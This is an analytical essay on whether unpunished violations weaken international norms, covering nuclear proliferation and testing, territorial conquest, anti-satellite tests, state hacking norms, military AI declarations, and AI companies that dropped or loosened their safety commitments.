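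Bell and colleagues (2023) see American nonproliferation policy as a success that depended on several kinds of power. Besides punishing weapons programmes, the United States used its influence over other countries' civilian nuclear industries, worked with the Soviet Union and pressed reluctant states to join the NPT. Many other governments probably did not want an expensive weapon that would alarm their neighbours. The threat of sanctions probably prevented some programmes, but nobody can say precisely how many.

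The evidence also comes from a superpower pressuring weaker states. Miller's argument implies that the threat of penalties should fail against states that don't depend on the enforcer, and no country has as much leverage over the United States or China as the United States had over Taiwan. His findings are encouraging for plans to keep most countries out of an AI race, but they give no reason to expect the United States and China to restrain themselves.

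They also support the sceptics in one respect. If states held back from building nuclear weapons mostly because they feared losing American support, they were weighing the consequences for themselves much as the sceptics assume, and the norm mainly gave the United States a widely accepted reason to make its demands.

### What has restrained the nuclear powers

Under the NPT, the five nuclear powers owe the other members "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race" and to disarmament (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). The treaty sets no deadline, so a violation is hard to prove. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested dozens of bombs, tried to prove one by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Most of those states did not accept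 the court's jurisdiction. Three cases went forward, but the court dismissed them in 2016 without deciding whether any state had broken the duty.

Nuclear arsenals have nevertheless shrunk, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to these cuts without being forced. Both wanted to save money and reduce the danger of war, especially as the Cold War ended, and each could check what the other was doing.

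The last treaty of this kind, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, so neither country would now violate it by building more weapons.

President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits while they negotiated a replacement (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). His administration wanted a new agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms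 Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December they had not begun negotiating limits. The Arms Control Association considered the promised dialogue useful but inadequate, because the three countries have belonged to a similar one with Britain and France since 2010. None of the three has faced a penalty for letting the last limits lapse.

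The moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted better. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the last announced nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017, and the five recognised nuclear powers have announced none since the 1990s.

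The United States has good reasons of its own not to resume full nuclear testing. It already has data from more than a thousand tests, and experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said other countries would probably follow and use the chance to catch up. This kind of restraint depends on expecting rivals to respond in kind and doesn't require a stronger power to punish anyone. It also works only while each side believes the others are keeping to the testing moratorium.

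That belief has weakened. In autumn 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements left it unclear whether he meant explosions. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, described it as an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

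Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to an allegation that China is secretly conducting nuclear tests in a way that makes them harder to detect. A country can muffle the shock waves by exploding a small device inside a large underground space. Such a test would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty, which China promised not to undermine when it signed. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that the United States was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China in October 2026. Visits might help settle whether the allegation is true. The treaty also provides for short-notice inspections, but these can't be used until it takes effect.

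## Whether an unpunished violation leads to more: conquest and anti-satellite tests

Governments that want to punish a violator often warn that an unpunished violation will lead to more. They may mean that the violator will do it again or that other states will copy it. Copying is better evidence that a norm is weakening, because a government that repeats its own violation may just want the same thing as before. Conquest and the destruction of satellites both have records long enough to check whether violations spread in this way.

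### What weakens a norm

Scholars disagree about whether challenging a norm always weakens it or can strengthen it by prompting other governments to restate it. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares six cases. Four are modern: the ban on torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the duty to prosecute grave crimes through the International Criminal Court (ICC), and the "responsibility to protect" people whose own government fails to protect them from atrocities. The other two are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy merchants.

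The outcome depended on what the challengers disputed. A government can accept a rule but argue that it doesn't apply to a particular case, as an invader does when it claims self-defence. Norms tend to survive such disputes unless the disputes become permanent. Norms are likely to weaken when challengers attack the rule itself, for example by arguing that strong countries are entitled to their neighbours' land.

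The challengers' power mattered in the two historical cases. Britain, then the leading naval power, campaigned against a slave trade that had long been profitable and widely accepted. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, use this as an example of how quickly an established practice can end once powerful states reject it. In the modern cases, challengers attacked the rule itself because they believed international institutions were treating them unfairly. If that holds more widely, letting strong states off lightly could gradually weaken the rules by convincing everyone else that they are rigged.

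Zimmermann and colleagues chose six norms that states were already disputing, and none concerns conquest or weapons, so we can't use their research to estimate how often an unpunished violation leads to more. Their findings do suggest looking at how violators justify themselves, as well as at the consequences they face.

### Small seizures instead of large wars

In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) credit the relative peace since 1945 to the outlawing of war, first by the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and then by the UN Charter. Vandenbroeck's *Might Unmake Right* repeats their count of more than 150 successful conquests in the century before the Second World War and fewer than ten in the decades after it.

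The political scientist Dan Altman finds a different pattern by counting attempted conquests, including small ones. His 2026 book uses data on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, a state attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped the victim would not fight for it, a strategy called a fait accompli.

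Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that the targets of conquest increasingly had few inhabitants and no garrison, which made war less likely. Seizures of such places have not declined. He concludes that states have learned to avoid aggression that is likely to start a war, but not to avoid taking territory. Taking territory is still risky. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 expecting Britain to accept the loss, but British forces took them back within weeks.

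This is a problem for defenders of the norm, because a rule against taking land by force ought to have reduced small seizures too. They can reply that the norm may be one reason large seizures now lead to war, since other governments are more willing to arm the victim. But Altman's findings also count against the idea that one breach leads to the next. Small seizures continued throughout the period, and he traces many of them to domestic politics, concern for image and the ambitions of military officers, none of which depend on whether another state got away with a conquest elsewhere.

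### Who would copy a conquest

A successful conquest could still lead to more. The conqueror may gain resources or a position from which to attack again. Smaller states with their own claims may join in for a share, as Hungary and Italy did in the Second World War, and rivals may seize land to limit the conqueror's gains, as the Soviet Union did in the Baltic states in 1940. The danger is greatest when the conqueror has large ambitions, since one that wanted only a single province may stop there.

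Other governments may also conclude that the victim's protectors won't help next time, though they should not generalise too far. American reluctance to arm Ukraine is a worrying sign for the rest of Europe, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the United States would defend Guyana against Venezuela, which claims two-thirds of Guyana's territory.

Finally, conquest may come to seem more acceptable. In a survey experiment by Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, Chinese participants prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. This is direct evidence that one violation can change attitudes to another, although the participants would not be the ones to order an attack.

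Against all this, most governments have no conquest in mind. One estimate sorts the world's pairs of neighbouring states in 2025 as follows.

| State of the border | Share of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|
| No territorial dispute ever, or none for at least 20 years | 80% |
| Last dispute settled within the past 20 years | 6% |
| Unresolved claim, but no military confrontation for at least 20 years | 7% |
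| Active dispute, with a military confrontation in the past 20 years | 7% (24 pairs) |

New disputes become very rare after two decades without one. People on both sides know whose police and taxes apply where, trade grows, and both countries would lose something by reopening the question.

In the sceptics' model, a government attacks if it would gain more than it expects to lose. Suppose it would gain 100 from seizing a province, the penalty would be 300 and the chance of attribution is 90 per cent. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that others will impose the penalty, it expects to lose 108 and holds back. Watching another conqueror go unpunished might lower that estimate to 30 per cent. Its expected loss then falls to 81, and it attacks. But a government that would gain only 10 from moving a long-settled border would attack only if it put that chance below 4 per cent. Copying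 should therefore appear first among the 24 pairs that are already close to fighting, and a general return to conquest would take much more than one unpunished case.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and surrendered the warheads. The last of them went to Russia in 1996.

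The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested the kind of protection that NATO members get.

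Russia therefore broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, but the United States and Britain did not break it by staying out of the fighting. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, and Russia refused to take part. Vladimir Putin argued that the uprising in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had signed nothing with it. In Zimmermann and colleagues' terms, he disputed how the promise applied, not the principle that states should keep promises.

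The memorandum didn't protect Ukraine, as sceptics say, but it is a poor test of whether enforceable agreements work because it contained no penalty, no inspections and no duty on anyone to act.

### What Russia paid in 2014 and in 2022

Russia has paid far more for the full-scale invasion of 2022 than it did for Crimea.

| Kind of penalty | After 2014 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Ukrainian resistance in the east, with few Western weapons | Ukrainian resistance with large supplies of Western weapons |
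| Economic | Limits on finance, arms and oil technology | About $300 billion in reserves frozen, and broad limits on trade, banking and oil sales |
| Diplomatic | Exclusion from the G8; a General Assembly vote of 100 to 11 in support of Ukraine's borders | Expulsion from the Council of Europe; an Assembly vote of 141 to 5 against the invasion |
| Legal | Slow court cases | A World Court order to stop the invasion, which Russia ignored; an ICC arrest warrant for Putin |
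| Reputational | Lost trust in Europe | More lost trust; Finland and Sweden joined NATO |

Russia's heaviest penalty by far was military. Between February 2022 and January 2025, the United States alone committed about $66 billion in military aid to Ukraine, and by mid-2025 Western estimates put Russian dead and wounded at close to a million. Ukraine, armed by other countries, therefore inflicted most of the punishment. A state that breaks a norm without attacking anyone would not face such resistance.

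In 2022, scholars agreed almost universally that sanctions would seriously damage Russia's economy but would not induce it to leave Ukraine, according to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Experts had been more divided when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Economists tended to think that sanctions would force Iraq out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it.

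So far they have been right. ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026) reports that growth fell from over 4 per cent a year in 2023–24 to an expected 0.6 per cent in 2026. By the end of July the budget deficit had reached 2.8 per cent of annual output, almost twice the original target for the year, and the government was paying up to 17 per cent interest on its bonds. Sanctions are only part of the reason. Military spending and Ukrainian drone attacks on refineries have also done damage. BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, forecast in October 2026 that growth would slow further in 2027, but judged that Russia could still pay for the war. The war in Iran has helped Russia somewhat by pushing up oil prices.

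*Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that peace talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 ended without a breakthrough, and that as of early December nobody had set a date for the next round. Russia was attacking Kyiv daily.

### Whether Crimea led to the full-scale invasion

Fazal (2025) suggests in *Conquests Are Back* that the half-hearted response to Russia's seizure of Crimea may have helped lead to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She thinks small seizures may harm the norm against conquest more than large ones, because they provoke less opposition and get other governments used to conquest. She argues that if Russia had attacked only the Donbas in 2022, it might have ended up with much the same territory and faced a weaker response.

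Russia took control of two Georgian regions in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and the consequences were bearable both times, which fits her argument. But this is only one state repeating its own behavior. Putin denies that Ukraine is a real nation, and he might have invaded in 2022 even if the sanctions of 2014 had been twice as severe. If he expected another mild reaction, he was badly wrong, because the one in 2022 was much harsher.

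There is less evidence that other states copy violations. Fazal cites Azerbaijan's capture of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew little response, but most governments already regarded that region as part of Azerbaijan. Venezuela held a referendum that year on its claim to Guyana's territory and did not invade. Rwanda, which Fazal accuses of using a rebel group to push into the Democratic Republic of Congo, insists that it isn't involved. Each of these governments either gave a reason why the rule didn't apply or denied breaking it, which Fazal takes as a sign that the norm still has influence.

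How the war ends may matter more than what Russia has suffered so far. Fazal most fears a settlement in which other governments formally recognise Russia's gains, because conquest would then have produced legal ownership. An informal ceasefire line would do less harm. *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that recognising a new border could serve Ukraine's interests. Both could be right, since a settlement that is good for Ukraine might still set a bad precedent for other countries with ambitious neighbours.

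### When the United States and its allies use force

Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, find that smaller nations face meaningful limits on using force, while major powers, particularly the United States, have considerable freedom to use it. Their main examples are NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which they consider a clear violation of the UN Charter.

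Other governments imposed almost no penalty on the United States for invading Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, but no country imposed significant sanctions, and two months after the invasion the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in Iraq, but most were killed by insurgents who were not fighting to uphold the UN Charter. The clearest damage to American and British credibility came ten years later, when the British parliament voted against joining a strike on Syria over the Ghouta gas attack. Several members said Iraq had taught them to distrust claims made to justify military action.

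Allies of the United States have also faced little punishment. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Congress cut off arms sales but restored them within four years, and Turkish troops are still there. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and later annexed them. The United States eventually recognised the annexation in 2019, under President Trump, and recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara the next year.

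The United States has used force more often since 2025. On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to stand trial in New York. Trump said the United States would "run" the country for a time and take control of its oil industry. The International Bar Association's *The new age of aggression* reports that world leaders and international lawyers swiftly condemned the raid, though some people welcomed Maduro's removal. American forces have also been bombing boats they suspect of carrying drugs. Monitors had counted at least 243 deaths by November, according to YAC News' *Families of people killed by U.S. strikes seek justice* (2026).

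The US administration defends its February attack on Iran partly as a way to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. The attack led to a naval blockade. Finucane and Ingber (2026) argue in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* that attacks on neutral ships to enforce the blockade point to American violations against four countries.

The penalties for all this have been mostly verbal. The United States holds a veto, and it is also the country that normally punishes violations. Felbermayr and colleagues found that the United States starts almost half of all sanctions cases in most years, compared with about a tenth for the European Union. When it breaks a rule, the other potential enforcers have little practice at acting without it. It has also retaliated against the ICC, sanctioning several judges after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister in 2024 over the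 war in Gaza. On 9 October 2026, according to YAC News, it sanctioned the court itself.

### Slow erosion or sudden collapse

Fazal expects more conquest if governments do nothing, and so do Hathaway and Shapiro, but they disagree about the main danger. Fazal expects the ban on conquest to erode slowly through small seizures that nobody bothers to oppose. Hathaway and Shapiro worry more about the United States. They think the ban worked largely because governments expected the United States and its allies to respond to violations, and they argue that Trump's threats to take Greenland and the Panama Canal undermine that expectation even if he never acts on them.

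*International Accountability for U.S. Crimes in the Caribbean and Pacific* (Begley, Farley and Harrison, 2026) similarly predicts that the boat strikes will embolden other violators if nobody acts. There is some evidence that violators borrow each other's excuses. Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea, and he mentioned Iraq on the morning he invaded Ukraine in 2022. But this doesn't show that he would have held back without those precedents, because a leader who has already decided to invade will look for the precedent that most embarrasses his critics.

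It is harder to tell whether the United States is now attacking the rule itself. Leila Sadat, a law professor, told the International Bar Association that its approach in Venezuela "isn't about stretching the law. It's about rejecting it." But the White House describes the raid as lawful self-defence, and it sent the Security Council a letter justifying the attack on Iran. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Finucane, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, finds that the letter gives no legal basis for the attack, but a government that had given up on the rule would have had little reason to write one. These are still disputes about how the rule applies. They are now so frequent, though, that they may be becoming permanent, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not expect a norm to survive permanent disputes unharmed.

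Hathaway and Patrick suggest that the double standard may have helped the ban to last, because strong states could pursue their interests without openly rejecting it. If so, punishing them consistently might have driven them out of the system sooner. This is speculative, and the leniency also made the ban look hypocritical to much of the world.

The ban on conquest might also survive in a form that protects fewer countries. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, points out that European empires took no colonial territory from each other between 1815 and 1914, while they were conquering much of Africa and Asia. He expects that recent events may change how states apply the ban rather than end it. If great powers respected each other's borders but treated their weaker neighbours as they liked, the arrangement would seem stable to the United States, Russia and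 China, but much less so to countries like Ukraine and Venezuela.

### Four destroyed satellites

No treaty prohibits a country from destroying its own satellite. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to consult others before any activity that might cause harmful interference, and voluntary UN guidelines from 2007 advise against deliberately creating long-lived debris, which travels at several kilometres a second and can wreck any spacecraft it hits. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. After the mid-1980s, countries informally refrained from destroying satellites for about twenty years, until China destroyed one.

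| Test | Approximate height | Debris that trackers catalogued | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 pieces | Protests; the United States reportedly shelved plans for joint space projects |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 pieces | Criticism from Russia and China |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | More than 100 pieces | Criticism from the head of NASA; a brief pause in cooperation |
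| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces | Condemnation by the United States and its allies |

Four countries destroyed satellites in tests over fifteen years, after two decades in which no country had. None of the four tests appears to have led to economic sanctions, so this looks like the spread of an unpunished violation.

The details make this less clear. The United States said it was destroying a failed spy satellite before its toxic fuel could reach the ground, though many critics saw the strike as a response to China. Russia had inherited Soviet experience with such weapons and had been testing its missile for years without hitting a target. India is the best evidence of copying, because its officials began to talk openly about acquiring the capability after the Chinese test. But India was responding to a rival's new weapon, and it would have had that reason even if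 other countries had punished China severely.

India had another motive for its anti-satellite test. Its first nuclear test had come too late for it to count as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some Indian strategists feared that a future ban on anti-satellite tests would likewise favour countries that had already tested. The prospect of a norm can therefore encourage the act it would forbid, at least among states that expect to be shut out.

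The later tests were also less harmful than China's. The United States and India both chose targets in low orbits, from which debris falls back to Earth much sooner, and cited this in their defence. Russia showed less restraint, and its test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

### A norm that came after the violations

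The Russian test led to a new effort to stop such tests. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 35 other countries have since made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. States have also built norms after earlier violations. They again banned the use of gas after the First World War, and they banned conquest in the UN Charter after the Second.

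Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites since 2007, only the United States has made the pledge so far. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The United States gave up little by pledging, since it had already shown that its missile worked and has more satellites to lose than any other country. About a fifth of UN members have made the pledge, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with rapid adoption.

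A few years without a test are also weak evidence that the pledge works. Between 2007 and 2021, countries destroyed a satellite about once every four years. If such tests occurred at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none. Russia and China also have reason to avoid making more debris, because it endangers their own satellites and crews.

The pledge covers only missile tests that destroy a satellite, so governments remain free to develop lasers, jammers and spacecraft that can disable satellites. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had accused Russia of developing such a weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. Putting one in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty but not the pledge, even if Russia had joined it.

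## What breaking voluntary rules on hacking and AI has cost so far

The pledge not to destroy satellites and most international rules on AI are voluntary. A government or company that breaks a voluntary rule may lose trust, but no court can punish it for that alone. State hacking has the longest record of what happens after such rules are broken, because governments agreed on voluntary norms for it in 2015 and have accused each other of breaking them ever since.

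### What the hacking norms forbid

The 11 UN norms had wide support from the start. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote them. All UN members then agreed by consensus to let the norms guide them (United Nations, 2021).

The norm against hacking critical infrastructure is narrow, though. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), it covers only hacking that "intentionally damages" things like power grids or impairs their use, and that also violates a state's obligations under international law. A government that breaks into a power company's network and waits there may not have broken the norm. American officials believe that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has been doing this to prepare for a possible conflict. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta,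 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

The rules on spying are even less clear, and none of the 11 norms mentions it. Some governments think spying is lawful if it does no harm on the other state's territory. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to hacking, agree. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) disputes this and notes that the African Union, which represents 55 states, does too. Most major powers spy on each other, so they have little interest in a rule against it.

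### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unusable. Its main target was Ukraine, but it spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide, and the Danish shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million recovering, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). A Pennsylvania hospital group lost access to its most important systems for about a week. NotPetya is the clearest known breach of the norm on critical infrastructure, because it did enormous damage and nobody could mistake it for spying.

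In February 2018, six governments publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, but only the United States promised consequences. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* lists the five organisations and 19 people it sanctioned the next month, most of them for interfering in that election. The sanctions for state hacking covered two intelligence agencies and six GRU officers, but both agencies and four of the officers had been under American sanctions since 2016, so NotPetya added at most two new names. The EU did not sanction the GRU unit responsible until July 2020.

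American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, the group's attacks continued after the earlier penalties, until at least October 2019. In April 2018, only weeks after the sanctions, it allegedly sent deceptive emails to the OPCW and the British laboratory that were investigating the Salisbury poisoning. The group's alleged attacks after the sanctions were all far less destructive than NotPetya, but this may not be because of the sanctions. NotPetya had probably spread much further than its makers intended, so they may not have wanted to repeat it anyway.

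Attacks on infrastructure have continued. In December 2025 hackers tried to disrupt Poland's power grid and failed. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* estimates that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. In 2026 Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16, a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, and responded with their first joint sanctions over hacking. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, but not Centre 16 itself.

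The security company ESET had attributed the Polish attack to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya, according to SecurityWeek. Investigators can therefore agree on the country but disagree about the agency. The difference hardly matters for an embargo on a whole country, but it matters a lot for sanctions on named officers, the usual government response to hacking.

### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

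Salt Typhoon is a Chinese group that broke into the networks of several large American telephone and internet companies and took data from presidential campaigns. In February 2026, an FBI official estimated that the group's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries and said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

The penalties have been small. Three days before President Biden left office, the United States sanctioned one Chinese company over the Salt Typhoon intrusions (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). In August 2025, 13 countries jointly and publicly named that company and two others. That December, Britain sanctioned two more Chinese companies for other hacking, which it said went "against agreed UN cyber principles". *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible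 activity* (2025), which announced the sanctions, also mentioned China's share of world growth and Britain's wish to cooperate with it. The EU sanctioned the same two companies in March 2026, one of them for enabling hacks of more than 65,000 devices in six member states. China told the EU to "correct its erroneous approach" (Meijer, 2026).

The United States had apparently planned to go much further. On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, to avoid upsetting a trade truce. Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* says the newspaper's sources were current and former American officials. Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* says the news agency could not immediately verify the story and the White House did not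 immediately respond. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios.

The report is probably true, because it fits other decisions from the same period. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* cites unnamed sources who said Washington had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations before a meeting between the two presidents. In Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, noted that earlier administrations had also softened their actions against China during economic talks. The United States treated Pakistan's nuclear programme in much the same way in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

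The United States still sanctions Chinese companies. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five linked to a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets (*Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)). But a start-up and its investors are much easier to punish than a ministry. The Treasury has also sanctioned alleged Iranian hackers, who have no trade truce to protect them. Those sanctions were part of a much larger economic campaign against Iran, so hacking may have been only one of the reasons for them (Starks, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of 'economic D-Day'* (2026)).

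At home, the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Regulators wrote security rules for telephone companies in response to Salt Typhoon, then dropped them. In September 2026, two leading senators proposed a bill giving government and industry up to 18 months to write voluntary best practices for companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

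Sceptics should be careful about using Salt Typhoon as evidence. If spying breaks no agreed norm, a weak response to it doesn't show that violations go unpunished. Governments may simply be tolerating from others what they do themselves. The Strategist's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response* warns that if the United States retaliated with more hacking, other states might conclude that such attacks are fair. NotPetya is much better evidence for the sceptics, because it broke a norm that Russia had helped to write and the penalties were still slight.

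### Military AI

Rules on military AI are newer and vaguer than the hacking norms. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries joined, but Russia and China did not. The United States and China both supported a 2023 call to action from a separate series of summits, known as REAIM. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

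Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that a norm spreads more easily if states can accept it, check whether others follow it and enforce it. They note that critics faulted both the American declaration and the REAIM call for not defining "responsible" AI. Vague wording makes a declaration easier to sign, but it also makes violations hard to identify, because a government could deploy almost any weapon and still describe its use as responsible.

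Any of these declarations would struggle to withstand the pressure that the war in Ukraine has put on restraint. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a reporter who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. Human operators still authorised strikes, but an electronic warfare expert said that Russia was using some drones that found and attacked targets on their own. After Russian soldiers disguised themselves as civilians, which the laws of war forbid when it is done to attack, Ukraine trained its drone pilots to treat more ambiguous targets as threats. One soldier had seen AI guidance lock onto a vehicle whether or not it was civilian.

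In this case the victim of a violation relaxed its own restraint, which is a more direct way for violations to spread than a distant government copying a conquest. Several soldiers still told the reporter that people should stay involved in decisions to kill. We can't tell how common such attitudes are from interviews with one side of one war.

AI has raised similar concerns in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target an AI system had suggested. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped human analysts. Outsiders can't easily check either account without access to the records.

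In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Russia voted against it. Ukraine abstained, though it had more reason than most states to fear Russian autonomous weapons. Ukraine is short of soldiers and has no ready substitute for drones, so its abstention fits the argument that states rarely give up a weapon they can't replace.

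Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and drones will probably have changed a great deal by then. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

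### Promises that AI companies changed or broke

AI companies have made many safety promises, and some have already broken, weakened or abandoned them. These four cases are among the best known.

| Promise | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligence | Dissolved the research team in May 2024; Fortune reported that the team never got that much | Public criticism, including from the team's departing co-leader |
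| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped the promise in February 2025 | Criticism from staff and human rights groups |
| Google, 2024: openness about the safety of its most advanced models | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing safety information | A protest letter from 60 British parliamentarians; Google denied breaking its promise |
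| Anthropic, 2023: no training of more dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Criticism from safety advocates |

None of these cases is known to have led to a fine. Google and Anthropic openly changed their own policies, so those two cases were not strictly violations. Such changes resemble lawful withdrawal from a treaty, except that a company can usually make them without months of notice.

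Companies also loosen their promises because of what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026, arguing that nobody would benefit if one company stopped while others went ahead. This reasoning is understandable, but it means that one careless company could lead several others to loosen their promises.

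In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and 11 companies scored nothing on protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, so the scores measure openness better than safety.

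The newest promises have similar weaknesses. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

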